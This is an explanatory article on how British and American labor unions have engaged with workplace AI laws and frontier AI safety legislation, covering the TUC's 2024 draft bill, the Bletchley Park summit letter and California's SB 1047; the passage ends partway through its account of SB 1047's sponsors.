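# Labor unions and frontier AI safety legislation

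## Unions, federations and two kinds of AI law

Since 2024 labor unions have taken public positions on laws that aim to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. That year the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national body of British unions, published its own draft bill on AI at work. In California the performers' union SAG-AFTRA asked the governor to sign SB 1047, a safety bill that he vetoed, and in 2025 unions backed its successor, SB 53, which became law. On 1 December 2026 the president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) called for a pause on dangerous frontier development until stated safeguards exist.

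Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, which statutes define mainly by the computing power used to train them. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, though the exact threshold varies by statute. Most union work on AI concerns surveillance of staff, automated firing and the replacement of workers rather than frontier models or catastrophic risk, and it mostly predates the unions' interest in frontier models. A union that backs a safety bill may therefore want what AI safety groups want, or it may have reasons of its own. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how unions work and what they give up by endorsing a bill.

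### Unions and federations

A union is an organization of workers who pay dues, elect officers and bargain as a group with employers over pay and conditions. Its contracts cover only the workplaces where it has won them, which is one reason unions also lobby for laws that also bind employers who have never signed a contract.

A federation is an organization of unions. The main one in the United States, the AFL-CIO, had 65 unions and 15 million workers in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It had 57 unions when its current leaders took office, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO's 30th Constitutional Convention kicked off in Minneapolis*. Those workers do very different jobs. SMART (2026), a member union of sheet metal and transport workers, mentions data center construction, freight trains, grocery stores and hotels.

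The AFL-CIO cannot simply commit these unions to a position on a bill. Article III of its constitution, in the 2001 version posted by the AFL-CIO (2017), provides that national unions are "not subordinate to, or subject to the general direction and control of" the federation. (Later conventions may have changed the wording.) The AFL-CIO does direct its state federations and its trade departments, through which unions in one industry work together. In an emergency, it can suspend a state federation's officers and take over its affairs before any hearing. Revoking a national union's charter takes a two-thirds roll-call vote at a convention, and the union can always leave first.

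Two of the largest American unions, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Teamsters, left the AFL-CIO in 2005. SEIU rejoined in January 2025.

Delegates to an AFL-CIO convention can pass a resolution, and on a roll call each national union casts one vote per member, so the big unions carry the most weight. But a union on the losing side keeps its own policy and lobbyists. An AFL-CIO endorsement is therefore decent evidence of what the federation's leaders or delegates decided, but poor evidence of where the electricians' or teachers' unions stand. A member union can also back a bill on which the federation has no view.

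The TUC, founded in 1868, is also a federation whose 47 member unions set their own policies. Together they have nearly five and a half million members, according to TUC's *Congress 2026 General Council Report* (2026). TUC's *What we do* gives an older figure of more than 5.3 million.

The other organizations that matter most have narrower memberships:

- SAG-AFTRA represents screen and voice actors, broadcasters and other performers. A studio can use AI to make a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of a real performer's voice or likeness, so its members face the technology as a direct competitor.
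- SEIU represents hospital and home care workers, janitors, security guards and public employees.
- The AFT represents teachers, other school and college staff, and some nurses. It has nearly 1.9 million members, and Sparks (2026), in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*, described it as wary of AI tools at its July convention.
- The Teamsters represent truck and delivery drivers and warehouse workers, among others. Their president, Sean O'Brien, is campaigning to keep robotaxis and autonomous trucks off the streets unless a human "safety operator" is involved, as Bomey (2026) reported in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*.
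- The building trades are the construction unions, such as those of electricians and plumbers. Data centers are work for their members, and some of these unions have formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight data center moratoriums, which are temporary bans on building them.
- The California Federation of Labor Unions is the AFL-CIO's state body. It covers 1,300 unions and 2.3 million members, many of whom also count toward the national total of 15 million, so the two figures should not be added.

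The AFT, SEIU and the electricians' and plumbers' unions all belong to the AFL-CIO, so the federation includes both workers who earn a living from the AI boom and workers who fear for their jobs because of it. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labor studies at a Cornell University center in Buffalo, told Bomey that "there is no single voice for labor."

### The same model under two laws

A frontier AI safety law puts duties on developers of frontier models to prevent catastrophic harm. A workplace AI law puts duties on employers who use AI to hire, watch, manage or dismiss people. News reports call both "AI regulation" and sometimes "AI safety", so readers can easily confuse support for one with support for the other.

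A frontier AI law applies to a company once a model's training run passes a certain amount of computing, even if no employer has used the model yet. The company then has to take steps such as publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents. The law is meant to address the risk that someone could use the finished model to help build a weapon, or that the model could cause a disaster by itself.

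A year later, a supermarket chain rents the same model to rank 3,000 applications for 40 jobs and interviews the top-ranked applicants. No one will die as a result, but an applicant with a gap in her work history may be ranked 2,900th and never learn why. Of the two kinds of law, only a workplace law could help her.

| | The model in training (frontier AI safety law) | The model ranking applicants (workplace AI law) |
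| --- | --- | --- |
| Who bears the duty | The company that develops the model | The employer that uses it |
| What triggers the duty | The scale of training: more than 10^26 computing operations under SB 53 | The use of the tool in a decision about a worker or applicant |
| Which harm the law addresses | Mass casualties or very large damage | An unfair or mistaken decision about somebody's job |
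| Who enforces it | The state attorney general, under SB 53 | Usually a labor agency, sometimes prosecutors as well |

Workplace laws cover different decisions. California's SB 947, which the legislature passed in 2026, covers firing and discipline. According to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), a release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the bill would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system for those decisions, and the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors would enforce it. Workers could not sue under it. SB 947 would not help the rejected supermarket applicant, because the release does not list hiring among the decisions the bill covers. New York City's Local Law 144 does cover hiring, and requires a bias audit of automated screening tools.

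Workplace and frontier AI laws have almost unrelated triggers. A workplace law can cover an employer that uses a crude scoring program from ten years ago, which no frontier law would reach, while a frontier law can cover a giant model that no personnel department uses. Complying with one kind of law also does not ensure compliance with the other, because a developer could carefully test its model for weapons knowledge and the model could still rank job applicants badly.

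A union's support for a workplace AI law is easy to explain, because the law regulates employers that unions already bargain with. Its reasons for backing a frontier law are less obvious, because frontier laws regulate a handful of technology companies where most unions have few members or none.

### How a California bill becomes law

Several of the important bills are Californian, and the state's procedure has a few quirks that affect what a union's support means.

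In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and the sponsor is usually someone else. *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) explains that a sponsor in California is the person or group who brought the idea or the language to the legislator, while a sponsor in Congress is the legislator whose name is on the bill. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, and Senator McNerney was its author.

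Legislators must normally wait 30 days after a bill's introduction before they act on it. The house's rules committee then sends it to a policy committee that handles the subject. Before the hearing, staff write a bill analysis, which explains how the bill would change current law. The analysis typically also lists the organizations for and against the bill, according to California Legislative Counsel's *A Guide for Accessing California Legislative Information on the Internet*. A majority of the committee's members must vote yes for the bill to advance. Bills that cost the state money go on to the Appropriations Committee, which can put them on its "suspense file", a holding list for a later hearing.

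The bill then goes to a floor vote. Most bills need 21 of the 40 senators or 41 of the 80 Assembly members, but a bill that spends money or takes effect immediately ordinarily needs two thirds, which is 27 senators or 54 Assembly members. The other house repeats the procedure. If it amends the bill, the first house must agree to the changes, a step called concurrence, or three members from each house try to work out a compromise. SB 947, which started in the Senate, passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and then won final Senate approval 28 to 10.

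The bill now goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or do nothing, in which case it becomes law because California has no "pocket veto", as California Department of General Services' *BILLS (AB/SB)* notes. The governor ordinarily has 12 days to act, but has longer for bills that arrive at the end of the session, as most big ones do. The deadline for those is 30 September in the second year of a session, such as 2024 or 2026, as Capitol Weekly explains. In a first year, such as 2025, it is 30 days after the legislature leaves for its recess, according to California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Governors Allowing Bills to Become Law Without Signature*. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but legislators almost never do it. SB 947 got 53 votes in the Assembly, one short of the number needed for an override.

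During those last weeks the text is fixed. The governor can cut spending items but otherwise can only approve or reject the bill. Outside groups still write to him. California Globe's *Enrolled Bill Reports and Gubernatorial Action* describes how organizations that supported a bill in the legislature now send letters requesting a signature, while opponents request a veto. A union's September letter may therefore be the last in a series that began in the spring, or the first thing the union wrote about the bill. The only way to tell is to check the earlier analyses, and even they are not a perfect check.

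### What a union's support costs, and what it proves

Sponsoring a bill takes more of a union's resources than any other way of supporting it. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as someone who "develops a measure and advocates its passage". This work takes months of staff time, negotiations over amendments, and favors that the union cannot then use on a different bill. Sponsorship is therefore good evidence that the union made the bill a priority, but not of its motive. A union and an AI safety group could sponsor the same bill for different reasons.

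In California, a lobbyist has to register after more than 25 contacts with decision makers in two months, and the Secretary of State publishes a directory of lobbyists and their clients. The directory shows that a union lobbies, but not which bills it lobbied on. Rallies and press conferences are easier to see but also easier to misread. The AFL-CIO announced in *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* that its president, Liz Shuler, had joined the heads of five state federations in Sacramento to press for "AI Safety Guardrails". The danger they meant was the loss of workers' jobs, rights and freedoms. Such an event shows that union leaders will spend time and publicity on AI, but it is not evidence of support for a frontier law unless the speakers name one.

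Registered support means that an organization took a formal position in favor of a bill and that staff listed it in an analysis. This takes roughly one letter, so a union with a permanent office in Sacramento can easily do it for a great many bills in a year. The position also applies to the bill as it stood at the time, and amendments can change a bill a lot. A missing name proves even less, since according to the Senate's glossary, bill analyses only "sometimes" identify major interest groups.

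A letter to the governor after the bill has passed takes even less staff time, because others have already gotten the bill through both houses. It shows that the union wanted the bill signed and would say so in writing, but not that the union shaped the text or helped pass it. The letter can still use up some of the governor's goodwill, which the union may need for its own bills that month.

A union officer's personal statement commits only the officer, though reporters tend to attribute to "the union" what its president says in open letters and interviews. The union itself takes a position by vote. At the AFT, for instance, convention delegates meet to plan the union's policy, and the president can hold opinions they have not voted on. A personal statement is fair evidence that the officer believes it and expects members to tolerate it, but it does not oblige the union to spend money on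 the issue.

The ranking is rough, because a building trades leader who spoke against a company that hires his members could lose more from one sentence than another union loses from a year of registered support.

Silence is the hardest position to interpret. It differs from opposition, which is recorded in bill analyses and in letters asking for a veto. A union that appears on neither side may have no opinion, lack the staff to work on the bill, or think a bill about training runs is outside its concerns. A federation may also stay silent because its member unions disagree and its officers don't want to choose between them.

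## The Trades Union Congress's draft AI bill in Britain, 2023 to 2026

In April 2024 the TUC published a complete bill on AI at work, with 52 sections and four schedules. Drafting it took far more effort than signing a letter, so it is good evidence of what the TUC wanted from Parliament. It was a model for ministers or MPs to take up, and the published copy still has "Presented by xxx" where a legislator's name would go. The bill covers only workplace AI, but while the lawyers were drafting it, the TUC also took a public position on frontier AI in a protest letter about the government's AI Safety Summit.

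### From a Commons motion to a finished draft

The groundwork for the TUC's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024) dates from March 2021, according to the bill's notes. That month the TUC published a report on how workers experience management by software, a legal report by the barristers Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters, and a manifesto, *Dignity at work and the AI revolution*. Allen and Masters found that British workers often could not learn how a system had judged them, and that they had weak protection against discriminatory algorithms and little say over the systems or the data.

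On 17 May 2023 the Labour MP Mick Whitley asked the House of Commons for permission to introduce a bill based on the manifesto. He used a procedure that gives a backbencher a short speech and a chance to present a bill, but such bills almost never become law. Whitley said of his own bill that he was "realistic about its chances" and hoped to start a conversation, according to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023).

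In his speech, Whitley mentioned disinformation, fraud and research suggesting that AI could automate 7% of British jobs within five years and 30% within 20. He acknowledged that his bill dealt with none of these. It would have made employers consult workers and unions before introducing AI, given people a right to human review of high-risk decisions, and made employers disprove discrimination by algorithm. The House agreed to let him present the bill and set a second reading for 24 November, but the bill fell when the parliamentary session ended in October.

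By then the TUC had started work on its own version. In September 2023 it set up a taskforce with the AI Law Consultancy, Allen and Masters's practice at Cloisters barristers' chambers, and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge University. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, and Gina Neff, the Minderoo Centre's executive director, co-chaired the taskforce.

The TUC's *The AI Bill project* describes how Allen and Masters drafted the bill. They sent each version to an advisory committee, which met on 21 September 2023, 23 November 2023 and 6 February 2024, and they revised the text after every meeting. The committee included five unions, MPs from several parties, research bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the technology industry's trade association techUK, and the CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers. The 21 unions in the TUC's AI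 working group also received the papers and could comment in writing. The lawyers finished on 20 February 2024, the TUC's executive committee approved the bill for publication on 5 March, and the TUC launched it on 18 April.

The TUC says the bill's policy is its own, not that of the organizations on the committee. So techUK's seat on the committee shows only that the industry had a chance to object in private.

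Computer Weekly reported a joint statement in which Allen and Masters said that nobody before them had "done the heavy lifting necessary to draft the legislation". That is a little unfair to Whitley, but his text was not ready when he spoke, and the TUC's was much longer and more detailed than anything he described.

### The letter about the Bletchley Park summit

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, between the committee's first two meetings. On 30 October, more than 100 organizations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC organized the letter with Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have a say over data and AI, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights.

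The signatories included the AFL-CIO, the European Trade Union Confederation, the International Trade Union Confederation and UNI Global, a world federation of service unions. Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute also signed. The Connected by Data release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), lists a few names that the TUC's release omits, such as the Open Data Institute.

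The signatories objected to both who took part in the summit and what it covered. They wrote that it had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". Bell went further in her own comment, saying that unions had been "denied proper representation". In the letter, which the TUC release prints in full, the signatories also called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote ‘existential risks’ of ‘frontier’ AI systems". They pointed out that the companies building those systems were also trying to shape the rules, and listed the harms they thought more urgent, beginning with "being fired from your job by algorithm".

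The letter is the clearest statement the TUC has signed on catastrophic risk, and its signatories were skeptical of the idea. They did not entirely dismiss future dangers, but argued that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This argument has some merit, since an agency that inspects hiring software would gain experience of testing systems and making companies comply. But it would learn nothing from that work about whether a model can help somebody make a weapon. A government could adopt everything the letter's organizers wanted on algorithmic firing and still have no rule on frontier models.

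The letter is much better evidence about the TUC than about the AFL-CIO, the main American federation, because the TUC organized it and spent staff time on it, while the AFL-CIO only had to sign. Still, the AFL-CIO had endorsed this criticism of the frontier agenda the year before California legislators took up SB 1047.

### What the draft requires of employers

Almost every duty in the draft applies when an employer uses AI for "high-risk decision-making". The term refers to serious effects on one person's working life, whereas in the frontier debate high risk usually means many deaths. Under section 6, a decision is high-risk if it could have "legal effects" on a worker, employee or jobseeker, or "other similarly significant effects". Schedule 2 lists twelve kinds of decision that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise, including recruitment, pay, working hours, discipline,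 dismissal, references and performance assessment.

The bill takes its "legal effects" wording from Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation, which at the time dealt only with decisions that a machine makes alone. Section 5 drops that limit and covers any decision that AI has "taken or supported", so a decision is still covered if a manager signs it off. According to the notes, the bill covers a supermarket that uses AI to set shift times from customer numbers, but not a bottle factory that uses it only to decide how many bottles to make. Routine filtering of a spreadsheet is not covered either.

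Before any high-risk use, the employer must write a Workplace AI Risk Assessment. This describes the system, its logic and its data. It also sets out the risks to workers' rights under health and safety, human rights, equality and data protection law, and the steps the employer will take to remove those risks. Later assessments must also cover how decisions made using the system have affected different groups, such as women or disabled people, how often a human reviewer changed a decision, and any harm at work.

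| Duty on the employer | When it applies | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment (section 14) | Before the first high-risk decision, then at least every 12 months | Contents only as far as reasonably practicable |
| Consulting staff and unions (sections 15 and 39) | At least a month before, then every 12 months | The employer decides in the end |
| Register of systems (section 16) | Within three months of first use | Only as far as reasonably practicable |
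| Personal explanation (section 17) | Within 28 days of a written request, which the person must make within three months | Not if impracticable, or if a human has already reconsidered the decision |
| Human reconsideration (section 18) | Within 28 days of a request, which the person must make within six months | Not if the employer cannot practicably give an explanation |
| Data for unions (section 38) | Within two months of a union's request | Anonymous unless members agree in writing |

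The union's right to consultation copies an existing duty to consult on mass redundancies. An employer that recognizes a union must give its representatives the information in the risk assessment and consult them "with a view to reaching agreement". This is weaker than a veto, because an employer who consults properly can go ahead without agreement. The TUC called the bill "ready-to-go" in its launch release, *UK is “losing race against time” to regulate AI in the workplace*, but the draft still needed a correction, which government lawyers could make easily. The consultation duty is in a new section 198C of the trade union act, while the clause on complaints refers to sections 198A and 198B, so a union might struggle to enforce the duty as written.

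The data right may matter more to unions day to day. A union could demand all the data on its members from up to the past year that the employer uses, or plans to use, for AI decisions, though any member could opt out. With data from several hundred people, a union could check for itself whether a scheduling system gives the worst shifts to the same group each month.

Under the Equality Act 2010, a claimant must first show facts that suggest discrimination, and only then must the employer disprove it. Section 29 of the draft bill removes the claimant's first step when the claim concerns an AI system, so the tribunal must find discrimination unless the employer disproves it. The drafters reason that a worker cannot see into a "black box" to collect those first facts.

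An employer that fails to disprove discrimination would still have a defense, but only if it did not build or modify the system, audited the system for discrimination at every stage of its development, and kept monitored safeguards against misuse by staff. Other companies in the supply chain could still be liable, but a manager who relied on the tool would not be.

Section 33 makes a dismissal automatically unfair, from the employee's first day, if the main reason was unfair reliance on high-risk AI decisions. When the TUC published the draft, most employees needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts that to six months from January 2027. In the drafters' example, a company fires an employee after six months because an AI tool had issued three warnings. The employee had asked for a human to look at the warnings, but nobody had done so before the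 dismissal, so the claim would succeed.

The draft also gives employees a right to disconnect outside working hours. Section 21 forbids the use of emotion recognition, software that guesses people's feelings from their faces or voices, only in high-risk decisions that harm the worker, although the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024) describes it as an outright workplace ban.

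The bill allows few exemptions. A minister could exempt employers with fewer than ten staff from the risk assessment, consultation, register, explanation, reconsideration and union data duties, but not from the discrimination rules. Companies could test new systems in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial during which a regulator suspends some of the rules. The act would take effect two years after Parliament passed it.

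### One rejected applicant under the draft

Suppose the supermarket chain in the earlier example is British and the draft bill is law. The chain's software ranked an applicant 2,900th out of 3,000 people for 40 jobs because of a gap in her work history.

The bill would cover the supermarket's software even though managers chose whom to interview, because the software supported that decision. Recruitment is on the Schedule 2 list, so the supermarket would have to prove that the ranking was not high-risk. It would also have to finish a risk assessment and consult its staff at least a month before ranking anybody. The applicant would not be consulted, because the consultation duties cover employees and workers but not jobseekers.

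A jobseeker rejected by a supermarket's software might not know that software had rejected her, because nothing in the draft bill requires the supermarket to tell her. She could look at the supermarket's register, which must be open to jobseekers. It would show the system, its purpose, the type of data and the date of the risk assessment, but not the assessment itself. If the supermarket had started using the tool last month, it might not be on the register yet.

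If she finds out and writes to the supermarket within three months, it has 28 days to explain in plain writing, for free, how the decision affected her personally. It can refuse if an explanation is not "reasonably practicable". The notes give an example of a fair refusal, in which a man wonders why he never saw an advertisement for nursing jobs on a platform with a million users. The supermarket would have a harder time refusing because it has 3,000 applications and a score for each.

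She can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision. That person must have suitable training and the power to change the result, and the deadline is again 28 days. She should ask for the explanation first, because she loses the right to one once a human has reconsidered the decision. A worse problem is that section 18 lifts the duty to reconsider whenever it is not reasonably practicable for the employer "to provide an explanation". Read literally, this would let a supermarket refuse both requests if its software is too opaque to explain. The drafters may have copied the line from section 17 by accident, since their notes on section 18 don't mention it, but it would exclude the applicants who most need a human to check the decision.

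If she had spent the gap raising children, she could claim sex discrimination, because women take such breaks more often than men. The supermarket would have to show that its system did not discriminate. If it could not, it might still avoid liability by proving that it had bought the tool, audited it and supervised its managers. She would then have to bring her claim against the software company. If she won, the tribunal could award compensation, including for injured feelings, and recommend changes to the system.

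If the gap in her work history had nothing to do with sex, disability or any other protected characteristic, she would have no discrimination claim, and no clause of the bill stops an employer from rejecting people for such gaps. She would get a reason for the rejection and possibly a review by a person.

### What the draft does not cover

The draft puts no duty on a company for training a model, no matter how large the model is. The definitions in section 4 mention "model training and re-training" once, as a step in an AI system's "value chain". Employers must describe that chain in their risk assessments, and must audit each stage to use the defense against discrimination claims.

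The audit requirement could put some indirect pressure on developers. An employer renting a frontier model would need information about its training data to audit it properly, and might buy from a rival if the developer refused to provide it. But the audit only covers discrimination, so a model that could explain how to culture a pathogen would still pass if it ranked men and women fairly.

The draft does not require anyone to test for dangerous capabilities or publish a safety plan, and it has no computing threshold. The only "incidents" it covers are cases where a high-risk decision harmed someone at work, which the employer records in its own assessment. Regulators could demand that assessment, and ignoring the demand would be an offense, but no developer would have to report anything. Only section 45, on sandboxes, directly addresses companies that develop and train systems, and it relaxes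 the rules.

None of this is a flaw in a workplace law, and the TUC never claimed that the bill would do more. Strikingly, though, the TUC opened its launch release by warning that OpenAI and Meta were about to release models capable of reasoning and planning, and it cited this progress as a reason for urgency before proposing rules for employers.

### Objections about breadth and cost

The law firm CMS noted in *Is the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation sustainable* that the draft defines "high-risk" broadly. Section 5 includes the word "supported" and Schedule 2 lists twelve categories, so the bill covers most software that a large employer uses to manage staff, including tools that only suggest shift times. If nearly everything is high-risk, employers may treat the assessment as a formality and give dangerous uses no more attention than trivial ones.

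The draft bill lets employers prove that a listed use is not high-risk and lets ministers issue guidance on how to do so. Its notes exclude processes that are simply automated, routine and "low impact". They suggest that the guidance might address decisions with a lot of human control, or ones that follow a process agreed with a union. Such guidance would help, but until it was written, a careful employer would assess everything.

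Cost is a harder objection, and the notes contain no estimate of it. About 2,960 of the supermarket's applicants would fail to get a job, and each could ask for a human reconsideration. The draft lets employers refuse "vexatious or excessive" requests, but the factors it lists are about one person asking repeatedly, not thousands of people asking once. At half an hour each, 2,960 reviews would take 1,480 hours, or about 40 weeks of full-time work for one person. In practice most applicants would not ask, but the supermarket could still have to read a good share of the 3,000 applications it bought the system to avoid reading.

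The drafters reply that employers keep the benefits of the technology, that the smallest firms may get an exemption, and that the audit defense protects those who buy a tool in good faith. Allen and Masters, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, also point out that claims would go to employment tribunals, where each side normally pays its own costs whoever wins. That lowers the risk for a losing employer but also makes claims cheaper to bring, so it might not reassure employers much.

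The Conservative government of the time objected to the whole approach. Its policy was to leave AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection and finance. According to Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like*, the government had just confirmed it had no plans to legislate. Linklaters thought the draft could still be influential. The TUC argued that Britain risked becoming an "international outlier", since the European Union had approved its AI Act weeks earlier.

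Another objection, from the workers' side, is that the draft permits too much. The TUC published the bill with a YouGov poll of 1,451 working adults, in which 77% opposed using AI for hiring decisions and 86% opposed it for firing, but the bill bans neither. The drafters' notes give the example of a woman whom an AI system repeatedly assigns to inferior projects. She loses her claim against her employer because it had audited the tool. Whitley would have made equality audits compulsory and public. The TUC's text still requires employers to assess equality risks, but it makes the full discrimination audit optional, and the audit serves mainly as protection in court.

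### What became of the draft after 2024

After Labour won the general election in July 2024, the TUC had more hope of persuading the government. The obvious place for its proposals was the Employment Rights Bill, the new government's main labor law. Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* (2025) records a House of Lords speaker on 21 July 2025 citing the TUC's draft as a model for risk assessments, consultation and human review. The act that Parliament passed that December contains none of those provisions, and no other part of the draft appears to have become law.

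The TUC kept asking for much the same things, but with more emphasis on money and bargaining. Its 2025 strategy paper called for stronger collective bargaining, changes to company tax and wider powers for regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *TUC calls for government crackdown on business AI shortcuts*. The TUC also wants unions to have a say over public funding for AI. About Manchester's *TUC calls for step change in UK approach to AI* reports a poll in which half the public agreed that workers and unions should have an equal say with business over AI's future, and 17% disagreed.

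The government has gone as far as consulting on workplace monitoring, and the TUC responded in *Make Work Pay*. In 2026 TUC Cymru, the TUC's Welsh body, published a report based on a workshop with 20 union representatives, who talked about using better rotas to shorten the working week. Shipton, in *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces*, quotes TUC Cymru's policy officer, Ceri Williams, saying that AI needs workers' input to deliver the promised productivity. More than two years after the draft bill, the unions were still asking for the consultation that its sections 15 and 39 would have required.

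### The British frontier bill that has not appeared

Britain has no frontier AI safety law. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but no law requires developers to submit them. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms.

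The TUC's *Motion 67 AI and worker protection*, for the 2025 Congress, condemned the delay to "a bill to regulate AI" that the government had promised before Christmas 2024. A year later, the TUC's *Motion 63 AI* complained of "continued delay". A government update on AI from 7 September 2026 lists no frontier bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

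On paper, these motions demanded a frontier AI safety law, because that was the bill Labour had promised. But the surrounding text is about other things, such as copyright, bias and workers' protection. Motion 63 also warned that AI could let a few powerful people manipulate the media and control information, and the Communication Workers Union wrote in the TUC's *Motion 61 AI for the benefit of workers and society* that AI must not be an excuse to concentrate economic power. Some AI safety researchers also worry about concentrated power, but neither passage concerns mass casualties or duties on developers to prevent them. It seems likelier that the unions wanted some kind of AI bill and complained about the one that was late. A motion is also only one union's proposal until Congress passes it.

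The TUC does not appear to have taken a position for or against a frontier bill. The signatories of the 2023 letter objected to the summit's priorities and guest list, not to rules for frontier developers. They accused those companies of shaping the rules for themselves, so the TUC could back a strict frontier law without contradicting the letter.

Ministers have recently moved closer to the safety argument when speaking to unions. On 15 September 2026 the First Secretary, Louise Haigh, told the TUC Congress that the government should "heed the warnings" of the people developing AI and put guardrails in place, according to BroadwayWorld's *Equity Calls for Personality Rights for Performers Following Louise Haigh AI Comments* (2026). Equity, the British performers' union, welcomed the speech and asked for a different measure, a legal right for performers to control digital replicas of their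 faces and voices, with a government consultation before the end of the year.

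## SB 1047 and SAG-AFTRA's letter, 2024

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of frontier models to guard against mass casualties and very large damage. It gave Californian unions a frontier bill to support or oppose, which British unions did not have. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

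Only a few unions took a position on SB 1047. The most prominent, SAG-AFTRA, stayed out of the debate until 9 September, when its lobbyist wrote to ask Governor Newsom to sign the bill. SAG-AFTRA belongs to the AFL-CIO, which ten months earlier had signed a British open letter that called the existential risks of frontier AI remote.

### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts could have risen only with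 inflation.

In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the bill's computing threshold was roughly ten times the computing used for any existing model. They also warned that if the cost of a run of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million, a dangerous model could fail the bill's cost test and fall outside the law, and the legislature would have to pass another bill to cover it.

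The bill's term for catastrophic harm was "critical harm", which meant one of these:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties.
- A model carries out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for them, and the result is mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
- A model acting with little human oversight does something that would be a crime if a person did it, with casualties or damage on the same scale.
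- Some other harm to public safety of comparable severity occurs.

The bill set no numerical threshold for mass casualties. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not be responsible if a model repeated what was in a chemistry textbook.

### What developers had to do

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. The company had to make a senior employee responsible for compliance and publish a copy of the protocol, though it could black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger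 public safety. The attorney general could ask for the full version.

The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model that it controlled. It had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure. This requirement worried people who publish open models, because they cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that an earlier draft would make developers responsible for uses beyond their control. The June amendments limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, and the final text kept that limit. Cloud companies also had to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

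SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. After release, the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, file a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Incidents could include the theft of a model, or a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

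None of this applied to a company that only used a model, such as the supermarket with its 3,000 applicants.

### Liability and whistleblowers

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training ($10 million for a $100 million training run), and 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages, or ask a court to order the developer to act before anyone was hurt. A court would judge whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", partly by comparing its protocol with those of its competitors.

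The whistleblower section resembles labor law more than any other part of the bill does. It barred developers from preventing employees from reporting violations of the safety rules to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or punishing them for doing so. Employees could also report that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law or the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. The protection extended to contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give monthly updates to the person who complained. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI employees who had gone public with their concerns, supported the bill.

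These protections would have covered the people who build frontier models, few of whom belong to a union. The bill gave organized labor no formal role in enforcement. It set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry, academics and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The Senate Rules Committee could have given one of its two open seats to a union official but didn't have to. British unions had complained of the same kind of exclusion from the Bletchley Park summit.

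### The sponsors and two registered unions

SB 1047 had three sponsors, none of them a union. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, and Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI. Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy, had different reasons for supporting the bill. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the computing and the large models that smaller firms needed, and it wanted the bill to ban price discrimination. The version that committees heard in the spring included such a ban, but the final text does not, and the group remained a sponsor anyway.

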